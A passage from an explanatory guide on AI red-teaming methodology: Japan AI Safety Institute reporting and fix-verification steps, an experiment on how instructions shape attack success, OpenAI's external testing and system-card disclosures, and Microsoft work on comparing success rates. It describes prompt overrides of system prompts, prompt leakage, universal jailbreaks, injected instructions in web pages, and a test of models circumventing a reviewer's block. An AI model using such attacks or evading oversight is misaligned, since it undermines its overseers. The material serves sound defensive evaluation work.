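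The final report doesn't contain enough information to compare results, even for the prepared procedures. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends setting the success criteria and the number of attempts in advance because a model's replies vary, but the final report doesn't give the number of attempts for each procedure. According to the report, the team also didn't necessarily prove that every attack would really succeed, since the aim was to find possible weaknesses.

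The team also assumed that the database contained a confidential document stored by mistake and a contaminated one planted by an attacker, so that the attacks had a chance of succeeding. The Japan AI Safety Institute says a real results report needn't mention this setup. A team that used it in a real exercise should probably record it anyway, because some of the attacks would fail if the next team tested a clean database, even if nobody had fixed anything.

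### Steps 9 and 10: keeping records and cleaning up

In step 9, the red team saves a record of what it did. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends keeping all the logs that an automated tool can produce. For manual testing, it suggests passing the traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the tester and the system and can save every input. When an attack succeeds, testers should also take screenshots of the reply and of anything that shows the extent of the damage.

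Testers using Microsoft's shared spreadsheet might enter only the harmful replies. A proxy records failed attempts too, so the team can count how many times it tried each attack. It also preserves the exact wording, which a tester might not remember after an afternoon of small changes.

The institute wants these records partly so that the organization can repeat an attack after a fix to check that the fix worked. The records may contain confidential information and working attacks, so the organization should protect them and decide how long to keep them. If it deletes them before the fix is ready, it may not be able to repeat the test.

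In step 10, the attack planners tell the relevant departments that the attacks are over and ask them to remove temporary accounts and restore any defenses that staff relaxed for the exercise. A filter left off by mistake would make the system less safe than it was before the exercise.

### Steps 11 to 14: two reports and a plan

In step 11, the attack planners analyze the results. They check with the manager and the security departments what conditions each weakness depends on and what damage it might cause. In the institute's exercise, the seven successful or possibly successful procedures came down to three weaknesses:

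- Users could make the system follow instructions that overrode its system prompt.
- The system didn't properly filter confidential documents.
- Users might be able to make the system reveal part of its system prompt.

One of the seven procedures came from a scenario about false data but exposed confidential documents in the database. If the team had counted results only by their original scenario, a reader looking for confidentiality problems might have missed this finding.

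In step 12, the attack planners write the results report. It gives the date and time of the tests, the conditions, the routes of attack and the scenarios. For each successful attack, it includes the input and the reply, the reason for calling it a success and the possible risk to the system. It also records whether the system's operators noticed the attack, and includes suggested fixes. The manager and other departments then review the report only for factual errors, because the Japan AI Safety Institute leaves the analysis of business impact for later.

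In step 13, the manager uses the results report to write the final report, which covers the likely effect on the business, the priority of each risk and the direction of possible improvements. The manager can present it to senior executives, who may care more about whether to delay a release than about the wording of an attack.

The weakness in the system prompt shows why it helps to keep the two reports separate. The results report would record that, on a certain date, an input made the system ignore its instructions. The final report rated most of the associated risks as high in impact but low in feasibility, for a total of 4, or medium, partly because only employees used the system, they reviewed its answers before showing anything to customers, and no other program acted on its output.

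If the company later connected the system to a program that runs commands, the same weakness would become more dangerous. But a new review procedure could lower the risk rating without making the model harder to attack. To find out whether a mitigation worked, a team should therefore compare the attack results as well as the risk ratings.

The ratings can also contain errors. The Japan AI Safety Institute rates one risk as medium impact and low feasibility, which should add up to 3, but prints a total of 4. The mistake doesn't change the priority, since both totals count as medium, and readers can spot it because the report includes the separate ratings and the scoring grid.

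The team rated the problem with confidential documents as a medium risk and the possible leak of the system prompt as a low risk. It found no high risks and concluded that the company didn't need emergency measures. It described the system as generally robust, but didn't rule out other weaknesses. The exercise didn't check whether the system's ordinary answers were true, even though the team had set a high standard for preventing misinformation.

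In step 14, the manager works with management and the security and risk departments to turn the final report into an improvement plan. The plan sets priorities by urgency and risk, and can include temporary as well as permanent measures. It can also change how people work, for example by requiring approval before anyone uploads a document. Once management approves the plan, the organization dissolves the red team.

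The table below shows how the main documents fit together.

| Stage | Document | Author | Contents | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Proposal | Manager, information security or information systems | Purpose, target, schedule, team, cost | Management decides whether to proceed |
| Step 3 | Red-teaming plan | Red team | System details, scope, schedule, work for each later step | Guides the exercise; provides a baseline for the next round |
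| Steps 6 and 7 | Risk and attack scenarios | Attack planners, with other staff for the risks | Threats, possible harm, ratings, routes of attack | Determine what to test; show what the team left out |
| Step 8 | Attack procedures | Attack planners | Inputs, settings, method of carrying out each attack | Let another tester repeat the attack |
| Step 9 | Test records | Red team | Logs, inputs, replies, screenshots | Support the results report; allow a rerun after a fix |
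| Step 12 | Results report | Attack planners | Conditions, successful attacks, evidence, possible fixes | Gives the manager the facts for the final report |
| Step 13 | Final report | Manager | Business impact, risk ratings, direction of improvements | Helps management choose what to fix |
| Step 14 | Improvement plan | Manager | Measures, priorities, schedule | Gives management a way to track progress |

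The results report contains working attacks, so the Japan AI Safety Institute calls for strict measures to prevent its disclosure.

### Step 15: checking the fixes

In step 15, the project team follows up on the improvements and reports its progress to management. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests confirming that a fix is in place by checking the system's settings, reviewing documents or, if necessary, red teaming again.

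These checks provide different amounts of evidence. In the exercise, one proposed fix was to scan documents for confidentiality markings as they entered the database. Checking the settings could confirm that the scanner was on, but not whether it recognized the markings or had dealt with documents already in the database. To find out, the company would need to repeat the attacks that had exposed the confidential documents.

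For a fair rerun, the team needs the original inputs in the same order, the same type of account and the same documents in the database. Apart from the fix, the configuration should match the first round's records. If a tester paraphrases an attack from memory and it fails, the new wording could be the reason rather than the fix.

Rerunning an attack once usually isn't enough to show that a fix worked. Suppose the attack succeeded in one of every five attempts before the fix. Even if the fix did nothing, a single rerun would have an 80 percent chance of failing. Ten independent reruns would all fail only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). The team can calculate this only if the first round's records include the failed attempts.

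Records are especially important under this guide because the red team has disbanded by step 15. The people who rerun the attacks may not have seen the originals, so they need a written record of which accounts and settings the team used.

Like Ofcom and Microsoft, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends further red teaming when the system changes, including after new security measures. A fix can also be a reason to widen the scope of the next round. In the exercise, the team postponed the scenario about mismatched access rights because the environment had no access rights to manage. The institute proposed access controls based on how confidential each document was, and if the company introduced them, that reason would no longer apply.

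## An experiment on instructions: how the plan shapes what is found

A team that widens the scope of its next round also has to rewrite its testers' instructions. New instructions can change the attack success rate even if the system stays the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect. They reviewed how instructions vary in practice, then had one AI model attack several others under 45 different sets of instructions.

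The work follows a 2024 survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, which found little standardization in the field. The term "framing effect" in the newer title comes from psychology, where researchers found that people's choices change when the same problem is worded differently.

### Thirteen ways instructions differ

The review covers 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. The researchers could only study public material. Some red teams publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention an exercise without describing its instructions.

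Feffer and colleagues used this material to identify thirteen dimensions on which instructions differ. The table groups them by the question each one answers, and its last column shows how the later experiment treated them.

| Question | Dimension | Range in practice | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is asked? | Specificity | Any bad behavior, or one named risk | Varied |
| | Length | One line to several hundred words | Recorded |
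| | Examples | None, or complete sample attacks | Recorded |
| | Definitions of harm | None, or categories with criteria | Recorded |
| | Target and access route | Chat window, or software access to a working AI agent | Models varied, access fixed |
| | Rules of conduct | Strict limits, or orders to ignore ethics | Came with the template |
| Who tests? | Expertise | None required, or a professional license | Fixed |
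| | Role | Attacking only, or judging and reporting too | Fixed |
| | Incentives | Pay, prizes, appeals to AI safety | Not applicable |
| With what resources? | Time and attempts | 30 minutes to two weeks, or a cap on queries | Fixed |
| | Timing | All testers at once, or each separately | Fixed |
| How are results judged? | Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag, or a score that guides the next attack | Fixed |
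| | Reporting format | Free-form, or a required template | Fixed |

The written briefing that Microsoft recommends would settle several of these, including the harms to look for and the time to spend. But two teams could follow that advice and still give their testers very different instructions. In the exercises reviewed, pay ranged from $38 for a single session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. One exercise limited testers' messages to 30 words.

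Instructions for human and AI attackers also tend to set opposite rules of conduct. People often receive a list of things they mustn't do, such as deleting data. Designers of automated attacks commonly tell the attacking model that it has no ethical limits, probably because it might otherwise refuse.

### Forty-five versions of the instructions

The researchers used five real sets of instructions as templates. The organizers had written them for human testers in exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute.

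The researchers combined each template with three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and "autonomy harm", meaning a loss of people's ability to make their own decisions or control their identity and work. They described each harm at three levels of specificity. For autonomy harm, they named only the general category in the broad version, named a subcategory, the misuse of intellectual property, in the middle version, and added a specific example in the narrow version, getting the model to produce a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*.

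Five templates, three harms and three levels make 45 combinations. The language model GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote the templates to fit each combination, mostly keeping their original structure.

The same model then acted as the red team, writing 100 attacks from each set of instructions and refining them with PAIR, a published method in which an attacking model revises its prompt after seeing the target's reply. The targets were five open-weight models, which anyone can download: three from Mistral, GLM-4.7-Flash itself and the larger GLM-5.2. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

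Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker, the refinement method and the judge the same throughout. The judge, another language model called Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. Differences in results between the sets of instructions therefore can't come from a more skilled tester or a stricter judge.

The researchers analyzed the results with a mixed model, a statistical method for data that fall into groups. In plain words, the model has this form:

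log odds of success = baseline + specificity + length + examples + definitions + target + template + kind of harm

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. The researchers wanted to estimate the effects of specificity, length, examples and definitions. The last three terms give each target, template and kind of harm its own starting level, so the model can separate the difficulty of attacking a particular target from the effects of the instructions.

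### Which instructions produced more harm

The table shows the attack success rates across all five targets, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad: 18.3% (±0.9); middle: 16.1% (±0.9); narrow: 17.3% (±0.9) |
| Length | Short: 18.0% (±0.9); medium: 14.9% (±0.8); long: 19.2% (±0.9) |
| Examples | With: 21.7% (±0.9); without: 14.4% (±0.6) |
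| Definitions of harm | With: 15.1% (±0.8); without: 18.7% (±0.7) |

All four properties had statistically significant effects in the mixed model, although definitions only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.042).

The overall figures for specificity don't show the large differences between harms. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate fell from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for autonomy harm and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent, then rose to 22.7 percent.

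Results varied even more for individual targets. Against GLM-5.2, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time (±3.2), while the middle version, about loss of life, succeeded only 5.1 percent (±2.0). Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm leads to attacks that a well-guarded model detects and refuses, while vaguer attacks get past its defenses.

They suggest that examples help because the attacker can imitate them, whereas a formal definition may draw attention to the line between acceptable and harmful content and prompt a refusal. They explain the effect of length by suggesting that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

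The instructions changed what the attacks were about as well as how often they worked. With the same target and the same middle-level instructions about psychological harm, Gray Swan's template led to an attack that cast the model as a moderator looking for distressed members of an online community, while Anthropic's led to one that cast it as a therapist talking to a client. A team using only one template might never have tried the other scenario.

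The researchers compared these effects with the effect of testing a different model. A typical change of model shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by about 1.24. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

That conclusion depends heavily on which models they tested. When they added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the variation between targets grew so much that the equivalent factor was about 5.7. Rewording the instructions is unlikely to make a very well-defended model look like a weak one. But a team that retests its own product is usually looking for a smaller difference, and the wording could easily affect the results as much as the mitigation does.

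### How strong the evidence is

The researchers varied the kind of harm and the specificity, so the evidence for those effects is experimental. They didn't vary length, examples or definitions independently, but recorded them after generating the instructions. The template alone determined whether an instruction included examples or definitions.

Only the templates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute contained examples, so the 7-point difference between instructions with and without examples comes from comparing two documents with three others. Those documents differ in many other ways. Gray Swan's template, for instance, was written for security professionals attacking a computer network, and its rewritten version about self-harm still allows testers to restart machines if necessary. If that version produced weak attacks, the lack of examples may have contributed little.

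The same problem applies to definitions, which only Meta's and the UK institute's templates included. A better test would compare the same template with and without examples or definitions, keeping everything else unchanged. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that differences between templates could explain part of these results.

Even the results for specificity need some care, because the researchers used only one subcategory and one example for each kind of harm. For autonomy harm, moving from broad to middle instructions also changed the topic from personal decisions to copyright. The success rate might have changed differently with another subcategory, such as surveillance.

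The comparison with the psychological framing effect does not quite fit. In psychology, only the presentation of the problem changes, whereas naming a different harm changes the task itself, so the results would be expected to change too. Varying the examples or length of the instructions is closer to framing in the psychological sense, but the evidence for their effects is weaker.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. An interval of ±0.9 points is about what 7,000 independent attacks would give, but these attacks came in batches of 100 from the same instructions, and all the instructions came from five templates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that, in tests of AI agents in general, running the same tasks again gives a better estimate for those tasks but doesn't add new ones.

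In the 20-task worked example from that 2026 paper, the apparent margin of error keeps shrinking with every repeated run if the analyst counts each run as a new task. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, intervals based on individual attempts were typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals based on whole tasks. The mixed model in the instruction experiment partly allows for this with a term for the template, but it has no term for the 45 individual sets of instructions.

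The success rate also treats minor and severe harms alike. The judge recorded a success when GLM-5.2 filled in a branding form for a new energy drink with Red Bull's name and a description of a logo. A reply with dangerous technical instructions would have counted the same.

### Repeating the experiment with a frontier model

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, which they leave unnamed until formal publication. With this model added as a sixth target, all four effects kept the same direction. When they analyzed the frontier model alone, specificity, examples and definitions still had significant effects, but length did not (p = 0.328).

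They also used a version of the frontier model to rewrite the instructions and carry out the attacks, and it succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash had. Specificity and length again had clear effects, but examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.182) did not in the main tests.

Those two effects became significant once the researchers dropped the template term from the mixed model. They argue that the term overlapped too much with examples and definitions, which never vary within a template. That is true, but without the term, any other difference between the templates can show up as an effect of examples or definitions. The repeat experiment therefore supports the finding on specificity well, but gives much weaker evidence on whether examples and definitions matter in themselves.

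### Would human testers respond in the same way?

All the attackers were AI models, although the templates were written for people. As a result, the AI attacker using KAIST's template lacked much of what the original participants had. The template comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), for which Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea because they attended universities outside Seoul. Participants used their own experiences of discrimination to work out how to expose bias in a chatbot, and they could consult cards with suggested strategies. The AI attacker had no such experiences, and its instructions mentioned a "Strategy Hint Card" without including one.

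An AI attacker can also misunderstand instructions in ways that a person probably wouldn't. One of its starting prompts for autonomy harm just asked the target to explain climate change. A confused human tester could have asked the organizers for help. But people get tired, skip parts of long instructions and copy one another's ideas, so instructions could affect them more or less than they affect an AI attacker.

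Some evidence suggests that instructions steer people too. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a Google model. A program assembled each tester's instructions from up to five settings, such as which safety rule to break, how hard to push and which demographic group to target. The most common themes in the conversations were gender stereotypes and racial bias, as intended.

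Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with two earlier exercises that gave people more open-ended instructions. Testers in an Anthropic exercise concentrated on malicious requests, while many at the DEF CON hacker conference asked about passwords and personal data. Open-ended instructions didn't lead to broader coverage, which is a caveat to Microsoft's advice to start with open-ended testing. But the three exercises also differed in their testers and models, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't run a controlled experiment.

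A stronger test would randomly assign human testers to different instructions and have them attack the same system for the same amount of time. Until someone does this, the exact percentages from the AI experiment shouldn't be used to predict or correct the results of a human exercise.

### When instructions change between rounds

In the experiment, the success rate of attacks on GLM-5.2 was 13.9 percent under broad instructions about physical harm and 5.1 percent under instructions narrowed to loss of life, with no filter added and no change to the model. If a developer had added a filter between two rounds of testing and the team had narrowed its instructions in the same way, the filter could have appeared to prevent nearly two-thirds of the successful attacks, even if it had no effect.

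The error can also go the other way. The success rate for psychological harm against one of the older Mistral models rose from 20.0 to 33.2 percent when the instructions went from the middle level to the narrow one. A change like that could make a useful mitigation look like a failure. Since the direction of the error depends on the model and the harm, a team can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

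If the instructions change between rounds, the team can't attribute a change in the success rate to the mitigation alone. The simplest solution is to reuse the original instructions on the new version of the system and report anything found with new instructions separately.

If the old version is still available, the team can also try the new instructions on both versions. For example, adding the filter might lower the success rate from 10 to 6 percent under the old instructions and from 5 to 3 percent under the new ones. Comparing the original 10 percent with the final 3 percent would mix the effect of the filter with the effect of the new wording.

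Replaying saved attacks avoids part of this problem, but the original instructions still influenced which attacks were in the set. If testers were told to look only for dangerous doses, replaying their attacks won't show whether the chatbot has become worse at handling questions about self-harm.

Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. Where publishing the full instructions would help attackers, they recommend describing them on the thirteen dimensions. That would help outsiders see whether two exercises were broadly similar, but the team should keep the exact wording. Language models can respond differently when the formatting changes but the meaning doesn't, so a summary wouldn't be enough to repeat an automated round.

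## OpenAI's external exercises: reporting which version was tested and how

Outsiders can't interpret a red team's findings unless they know which version of the system it attacked, even if they have the team's exact instructions. OpenAI has to record the version carefully because testers often start work while the company is still training the model and building its safeguards. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain how the company has run exercises with outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They describe their own employer's practice and don't compare it with alternatives.

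### Choosing the testers

OpenAI's staff first decide which areas to test, because they have seen early results and know what the new model can probably do. They try to give each area guiding questions. In cybersecurity, they might ask whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or less dependent on expertise. The outside testers can then narrow or widen the list.

The areas largely determine whom OpenAI recruits. For the language model GPT-4, it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility of the model acting autonomously or seeking power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias in images was more relevant. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' languages, locations, ages and education.

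Outside testers are less likely than employees to have a stake in the release, but they can have interests of their own, since early access to a model could give them a head start in research or business. If a developer reports its testers' backgrounds and focus areas, readers can at least judge which problems the testers were likely to find or miss.

### Which version the testers receive

Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access, each suited to a different purpose.

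| Version | What testers can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's early abilities and underlying risks | Harder to use, and unlike the final product in safety |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests; abilities gained in later training | Still unlike the final product in safety |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether filters and similar measures work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement used in production |
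| After release | How the full product behaves, including enforcement | Users already have access |

Testing an early version of a model can overstate or understate the risks of the finished product. The early version may give harmful answers that the finished product would block. It may also lack abilities that the model gains in later training, so testers can miss risks that appear only near the end.

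### How testers reach the model and record findings

OpenAI has given testers access through an API, the consumer product and special feedback platforms. With an API, testers can write programs that send many prompts. The consumer product comes closest to what ordinary users see. A feedback platform can show several replies to one prompt side by side, which makes it easier to notice when a model refuses a request in one reply and complies in another.

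The interface also affects what testers look for. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labeling tool leads testers through specific tasks and produces more structured data. A team that switches interfaces between rounds should therefore report the switch, even if the model is the same.

Testers usually record the prompt and reply (or the whole conversation), the category of harm, a risk level, and their reasons for choosing that level. The reasons are useful later because one tester's "medium" may be another's "high". This list covers only common elements. It omits the date, which Microsoft's suggested fields include, and the model version. A testing platform could save both automatically, but a tester who copies replies out of a chat window would have to add them by hand.

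### When the system changes during the exercise

In an early example, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually enlisted 41 researchers and professionals in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to education and law. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the experts had access to early versions of the model and to versions with mitigations still in development. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, tested those, adjusted its priorities, and ran more rounds as it added safeguards.

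OpenAI reduced the risk in many of the areas the experts identified, though some risks remained. The Frontier Model Forum's account doesn't match findings to versions or dates. Suppose one chemist obtained dangerous instructions in September and another failed to in January. Their findings might be evidence that a safeguard worked, but without versions and dates, the findings would look like two experts disagreeing about the same model.

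OpenAI disclosed more about the testing of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, in its system card (a report that a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). More than 100 testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. They received snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safety work. In the first phase, 10 testers used early versions still in development. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and the full iPhone app in the last. A reader who knows which phase a finding came from can tell roughly what the tester was using.

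In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many prohibited requests. It took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

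OpenAI also reports that its final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external campaigns. Those were different attacks, so this result doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the weakness the institute found. Because OpenAI disclosed the configuration problem, readers can see that the institute confirmed the weakness but not the repair.

### From a tester's note to a repeatable test

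While testing GPT-4o, red teamers noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. This raised concerns about fraud and impersonation, and it was also a fault in the product. After an exercise, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the reply violates it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

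To address the voice problem, OpenAI decided that the assistant should always speak in one of its preset voices. Ahmad and colleagues report that the testers' data then helped the company develop mitigations, along with automated evaluations that detect when the output departs from the preset voice. The evaluations depended on this decision as well as the mitigations, because a program can't count departures until somebody has defined the correct voice.

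A policy change can also affect the results of later rounds. If the pharmacy chatbot's developer decided that any specific dose was unacceptable without a doctor's advice, some replies that judges had passed would now count as failures. The team would need to judge the old replies again under the new rule before comparing the two rounds.

Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these, OpenAI expanded the testers' prompts into a larger test by having GPT-4 generate similar ones. A language model normally rewrites a user's request before DALL-E 3 draws anything, so the test checked whether that model refused prohibited requests or rewrote them sufficiently. Another GPT-4 program judged the responses.

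OpenAI can repeat this kind of test quickly and cheaply after each update. But this one checks the step before the image generator, so a good score wouldn't show that the generator was safe if a prohibited prompt reached it. To compare its results with earlier ones, a later team would need to reuse the same generated prompts and judge.

### The criticism that public accounts are too vague

In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six public accounts of red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat, along with 104 research papers. The exercises varied widely in purpose, testers, methods and resources, and there was no standard for what their organizers should disclose.

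Only three of the six accounts included specific examples of harmful behavior. One of these, from Anthropic, came with a full dataset of 38,961 attacks. Organizers usually reported what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts, and none gave the full cost of an exercise. All six exercises found problems, but none led organizers to withhold the model. Organizers often left out the details of their mitigations, so Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell whether those mitigations were good enough.

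A related weakness was that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. The researchers recommend defining such harms and justifying the definitions before testing begins.

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk "verges on security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They still see value in the practice, since each of the six exercises found harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because companies may do careful work without publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a vague report whether the exercise was done well.

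### Checking a 2026 system card against the question bank

To make future exercises clearer, Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions to ask before, during and after testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, shows how many of these questions one developer now answers publicly. The table compares the main questions with the card's section on red teaming for jailbreaks and the safeguards it describes.

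| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What the red-teaming section leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Before:** Which system and version? | Astra with its safeguards, which the card describes at length | The exact version, safeguard settings and dates for the outside testing |
| Which risks, and why? | Biological and cyber misuse, with priority for universal jailbreaks because they are reusable | Details of the biological scenarios |
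| What counts as success? | The attack unlocks prohibited behavior and leaves the model able to do the task | The numerical cutoffs |
| **During:** Who tested? | Internal teams, automated attackers and four private organizations | The four organizations' names, team sizes and fields of expertise |
| With what resources? | An estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated testing | Hours or budget for the four organizations |
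| With what access and instructions? | A testing API that showed which stage of the safeguards blocked an attempt | The wording of the instructions |
| **After:** What did they find? | The four organizations found no qualifying jailbreaks; automated searches found some | The number of attempts and of jailbreaks found |
| What was the mitigation, and did it work? | OpenAI added mitigations and is still testing them | What they were, and results before and after |

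OpenAI answers the questions about risks and access fairly well, but it gives much less information about the exact version tested, the effort spent on testing and the effect of the mitigations. A later team would need that information to compare its results with OpenAI's.

The four organizations found no qualifying jailbreak, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how long they tried. For GPT-5.5, readers at least know that one expert team needed six hours to find a jailbreak. OpenAI judges a jailbreak by how much prohibited behavior it unlocks and then by how much it weakens the model, so the testers may have found minor jailbreaks that didn't qualify.

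Figures for effort need definitions as well. For the preview of GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. The 200,000 hours for Astra cover only one measured portion of the work and exclude the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also reports that its newer attackers are more efficient, so readers can't tell from the two totals which model faced the more thorough search.

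### Where the card supports a comparison

Other parts of the card describe the testing in more detail. The AI security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 saved attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. For each scenario, it estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. OpenAI reports an average of 8.5 percent for Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on the same benchmark.

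SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If SecureBio had reported only the first comparison, readers wouldn't know that the improvement came with more unnecessary refusals.

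The largest improvement in the card needs more caution. On a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, Astra resisted 97.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8 percent. OpenAI explains that attacking models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected. Prompts written to defeat Astra would probably lower its score. But OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra can't have scored well merely by learning one attacker's style.

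Tests can change too, sometimes within the same document. One test measures how often a model tries to get around a block after an automated reviewer stops its action. The original card gave a rate of 5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 22, OpenAI added results from a slightly updated version of the test, in which the model's rate was 7.3 percent. The new test may explain the difference, but so might chance or a change in the model, since OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may come from later model versions.

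The same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. It listed both changes in a dated log at the top of the card. Anyone who uses a figure from the card as a baseline should note which edition it came from.

### What a developer can disclose safely

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a little-known jailbreak could help people misuse the model before anyone fixes it. The Astra card's discussion of safeguards against severe misuse is a public summary of an internal report that contains information that might help attackers. OpenAI also kept its biological scenarios out of the card but showed them to selected outside experts for feedback.

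This argument applies strongly to working attacks and much less to basic facts about the exercise. Ahmad and colleagues themselves say a developer might disclose which versions testers used and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. Feffer and colleagues add any important risks the team knowingly left untested and the cost of the exercise, which they consider fairly low-risk to publish.

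In one of its own tests, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then realized that the browser build lacked some of the defenses in the public release. OpenAI had Astra adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the browser's name, the detailed configuration and the workings of the attack because the flaws might still be unpatched. Readers still learn what kind of target it was, how long the work took and why Astra had to adapt its first attack.

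A developer could report a repair in much the same way. It could publish a label for each configuration, the testing dates, the number of saved attacks, and how many succeeded before and after the mitigation, while keeping the prompts and full settings private. Even these numbers could help an attacker if they pointed to an unfixed weakness, so the developer might wait to publish them until after the fix. Under the question bank, developers can delay publication but are asked to give a reason.

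Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's count. An independent tester with confidential access could check it by rerunning the saved attacks, if the developer supplies the configuration it releases. The UK institute's experience with GPT-5.5 shows that the developer and the tester should confirm they have the right configuration before the retest begins.

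## Microsoft researchers on attack success rates: when two results can be compared

A tester can rerun saved attacks on the right configuration and still reach the wrong conclusion, because two attack success rates don't always measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and four other Microsoft employees argue that many published comparisons of success rates are unsound. They set out conditions for a meaningful comparison and show how several well-known jailbreak studies fail to meet them.

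The researchers picked examples that illustrate the problem, so their paper doesn't show how common it is. Most of the examples compare one attack method or model with another, but the argument also applies to comparing one system before and after a mitigation.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with an imaginary medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40 percent on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment better also means making a claim about future patients and assuming that three-year survival is a good definition of "better". Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, however many patients took part.

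Similarly, a red team observes a success rate for particular prompts and replies, but it wants to know how likely a certain kind of attack is to succeed in general. Statisticians call the observed figure an estimate and the unknown quantity an estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand with a threat model, which has three parts:

- the success criteria, which specify exactly which replies to a request count as undesirable;
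- the distribution of goals, which is the range of harmful requests that the test represents and how often each kind occurs;
- the conditions, which include the attackers' knowledge, resources and permitted methods.

A team can't test every possible request or assess every reply perfectly, so it uses a list of prompts to approximate the full distribution of requests and a judge to approximate the success criteria. It also needs a rule for combining several attempts into one rate.

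The researchers then give two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two estimands to be comparable for the claim the team wants to make. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival breaks this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires each success rate to accurately measure its own estimand. A trial would break this condition if its records often misstated who had died.

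A definition of harm has to be relevant to safety as well as precise. A team that defined a harmful reply as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" could count such replies perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

### An invented example: from 24 percent to 15 percent

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's team writes 80 prompts meant to elicit dangerous doses. (The numbers here are invented.) The team tries each prompt five times, and 96 of the 400 attempts succeed. The developer then adds a filter, the team repeats the test, and 60 attempts succeed. The success rate has fallen from 24 to 15 percent.

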